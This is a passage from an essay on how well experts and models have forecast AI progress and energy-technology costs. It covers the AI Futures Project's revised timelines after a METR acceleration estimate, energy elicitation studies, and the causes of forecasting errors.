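Cotra's forecast was much further off on algorithmic progress than on spending. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found Cotra close on both spending and the price of computing. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency actually tripled each year. Over five years, that multiplies effective compute by 243, while the halving times Cotra assumed multiply it by between 2.7 and 5.7. The forecast was therefore off by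 a factor of roughly 40 to 90 on algorithms, compared with a factor of two on spending.

### The miss of November 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts from its model of how AI speeds up its own development. Less than three months later METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest of the three, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

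It looks like some of the people who expected the fastest progress were clearly wrong, but the 1.7 is itself an estimate. If the overall speed-up was 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, and AI caused 80% of it, as METR guessed, then AI made progress only 1.24 times as fast. That figure would conflict much less with the model.

How much a forecaster should update on METR's result depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7. If METR was three times as likely to report its result with an acceleration that large as without one, the probability rises to 11%. If it was ten times as likely, the probability rises to 29%. It would have to be more than 24 times as likely for the probability to pass 50%. A forecaster who already doubted the model for other reasons could reasonably update further.

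Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts considerably. They now focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of this arriving before 2029. In November every member of the group forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They name METR's report as the largest of many influences.

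They also tried several ways of calculating the new date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The August model, keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
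| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the hardest to trust. It comes from a model that had just failed, using only the runs to which the model had given a low probability. If the model failed because its equations are wrong, those runs may be no better a guide than the rest. The date also moved later when the runs had to match a second figure, an acceleration of 1.2 in May. The other methods don't use the full August model, but several of them rely on information about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be.

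The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion, so it is unclear whether the fault was in one number or in the model's design. A wrong number would be easy to correct, but a flawed design would make the revised dates doubtful too.

### A longer record from energy technology

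Energy researchers have asked experts similar hypothetical questions for much longer. Governments wanted to know how much public research money would reduce the cost of solar, nuclear and other technologies. Study teams in the United States and Europe therefore asked specialists for quantiles of future costs, often for 2030, under several research budgets, such as current funding and a much larger amount. As with questions about training requirements, the expert has to estimate what an input would achieve when nobody has yet provided it.

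In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon (2021) checked experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. They did the same for simple statistical models, giving each model only the data available in the year of its forecast. One kind of model assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

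The models did better than the experts on average, but both underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies, probably because government policy and growing markets changed the whole industry. Since the models' trend lines missed in the same direction, the error wasn't due to expert judgement alone. In forecasts for 2030, however, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is a common sign of overconfidence.

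A larger survey, on wind power, had a similar result. In 2015, Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 specialists, who expected the cost of wind energy to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030. The cost fell so fast over the next five years that when the researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the forecasts of the cost in 2050 were about half those made in 2015.

Experts have also overestimated technological progress. In the existential risk tournament, the median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median specialist had expected 600,000 and the median superforecaster 320,000. Assuming that progress will be faster than experts say is therefore not a reliable way to correct their forecasts.

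Governments set only one energy budget, so nobody can observe what the costs would have been under the others. An expert may predict the actual cost well and still be wrong about how much extra money would have helped. The same problem affects estimates of training requirements. Experts on the automated coder also have no earlier automated coders to study, while energy experts had decades of price data for the technologies they were judging.

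### Why experts get it wrong

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle their differences over when to trust experienced people's intuition. Kahneman was known for his work on errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They agreed on two requirements. The environment has to be regular enough for the same signs to predict the same results, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both requirements, unlike political analysts predicting events decades ahead, who meet neither.

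Forecasts of AI benchmarks fall between these cases. The results arrive within a year or two, and some people learn from them. The machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment improved in the second year, and Todd made more accurate forecasts after correcting two mistakes by the end of 2025. The superforecasters in the experiment saw the same results, but their forecasts stayed too low, so feedback alone isn't enough. The conditions for learning about training requirements are much worse. Large runs are rare, methods change between them and experts never find out the right answer, so an expert who "just feels" that the factor is 30 has had no opportunity to develop that intuition.

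A more specific explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a rapidly growing series of numbers and asked them to continue it. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of it improved the answers.

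One of Todd's mistakes was of this kind. A benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so on a steady trend a score of 10% may next rise to 20%, not 12%. But the bias can't account for every miss. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their revenue forecasts and found that many had assumed revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year. These forecasters understood that growth was exponential but chose too low a rate. In early 2025 forecasters also had to decide whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible given the uncertainty but turned out too low.

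The third proposed cause is that experts know their own specialty better than the rest of the problem. The tournament results only partly fit this explanation. Specialists predicted more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Two fields are too few to tell whether the specialists knew more about AI or are just optimistic about whatever field they work in.

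There is better evidence that specialists overlook what lies outside their field. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan, 2021) reports a pilot study in which some forecasters were first briefed on policy, economic and social influences on a technology. The briefed forecasters gave wider ranges than those who received no help. For the automated coder, the equivalent would be to brief engineers on how companies decide whether to trust an AI with a job, and managers on how capability grows with compute.

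### Why not just use a trend?

Extrapolating a trend still requires judgement, even though simple rules beat individual forecasters in the tournament and models beat experts on energy costs, because someone has to choose the trend. Suppose AI's ability at some task doubled every seven months for several years and then every four months for the last two. Over the next two years, the slower rate would give an elevenfold improvement and the faster one a 64-fold improvement. The data can't show which rate will hold, so whoever picks one is making a forecast. Users of Wright's law have a similar problem, because they have to predict how many solar panels will be produced before they can predict what the panels will cost.

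Judgement matters more for a training requirement, because a trend in effective compute can show when developers will have a thousand times today's amount, but not whether that is enough to train an automated coder. Someone has to estimate the requirement, whether in an elicitation or in a spreadsheet.

Writing a judgement down as a probability at least lets others find the mistake. The AI Futures Project published its distributions in August, so anyone can see that it gave an acceleration of 1.7 a probability of less than 4%. But a company leader who says that something could happen within six months gives no probability and often no definition, so the verdict that leaders were "only a little" too optimistic depends on how the scorer interprets their words.

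A team can use both methods by calculating a trend forecast first, then asking each expert how far to adjust it and why. Once a question resolves, the team can check whether the adjustments made the forecast more accurate. If an expert's adjustments have made near-term forecasts worse, the team should require unusually good reasons for that expert's adjustment to the estimate for the automated coder.
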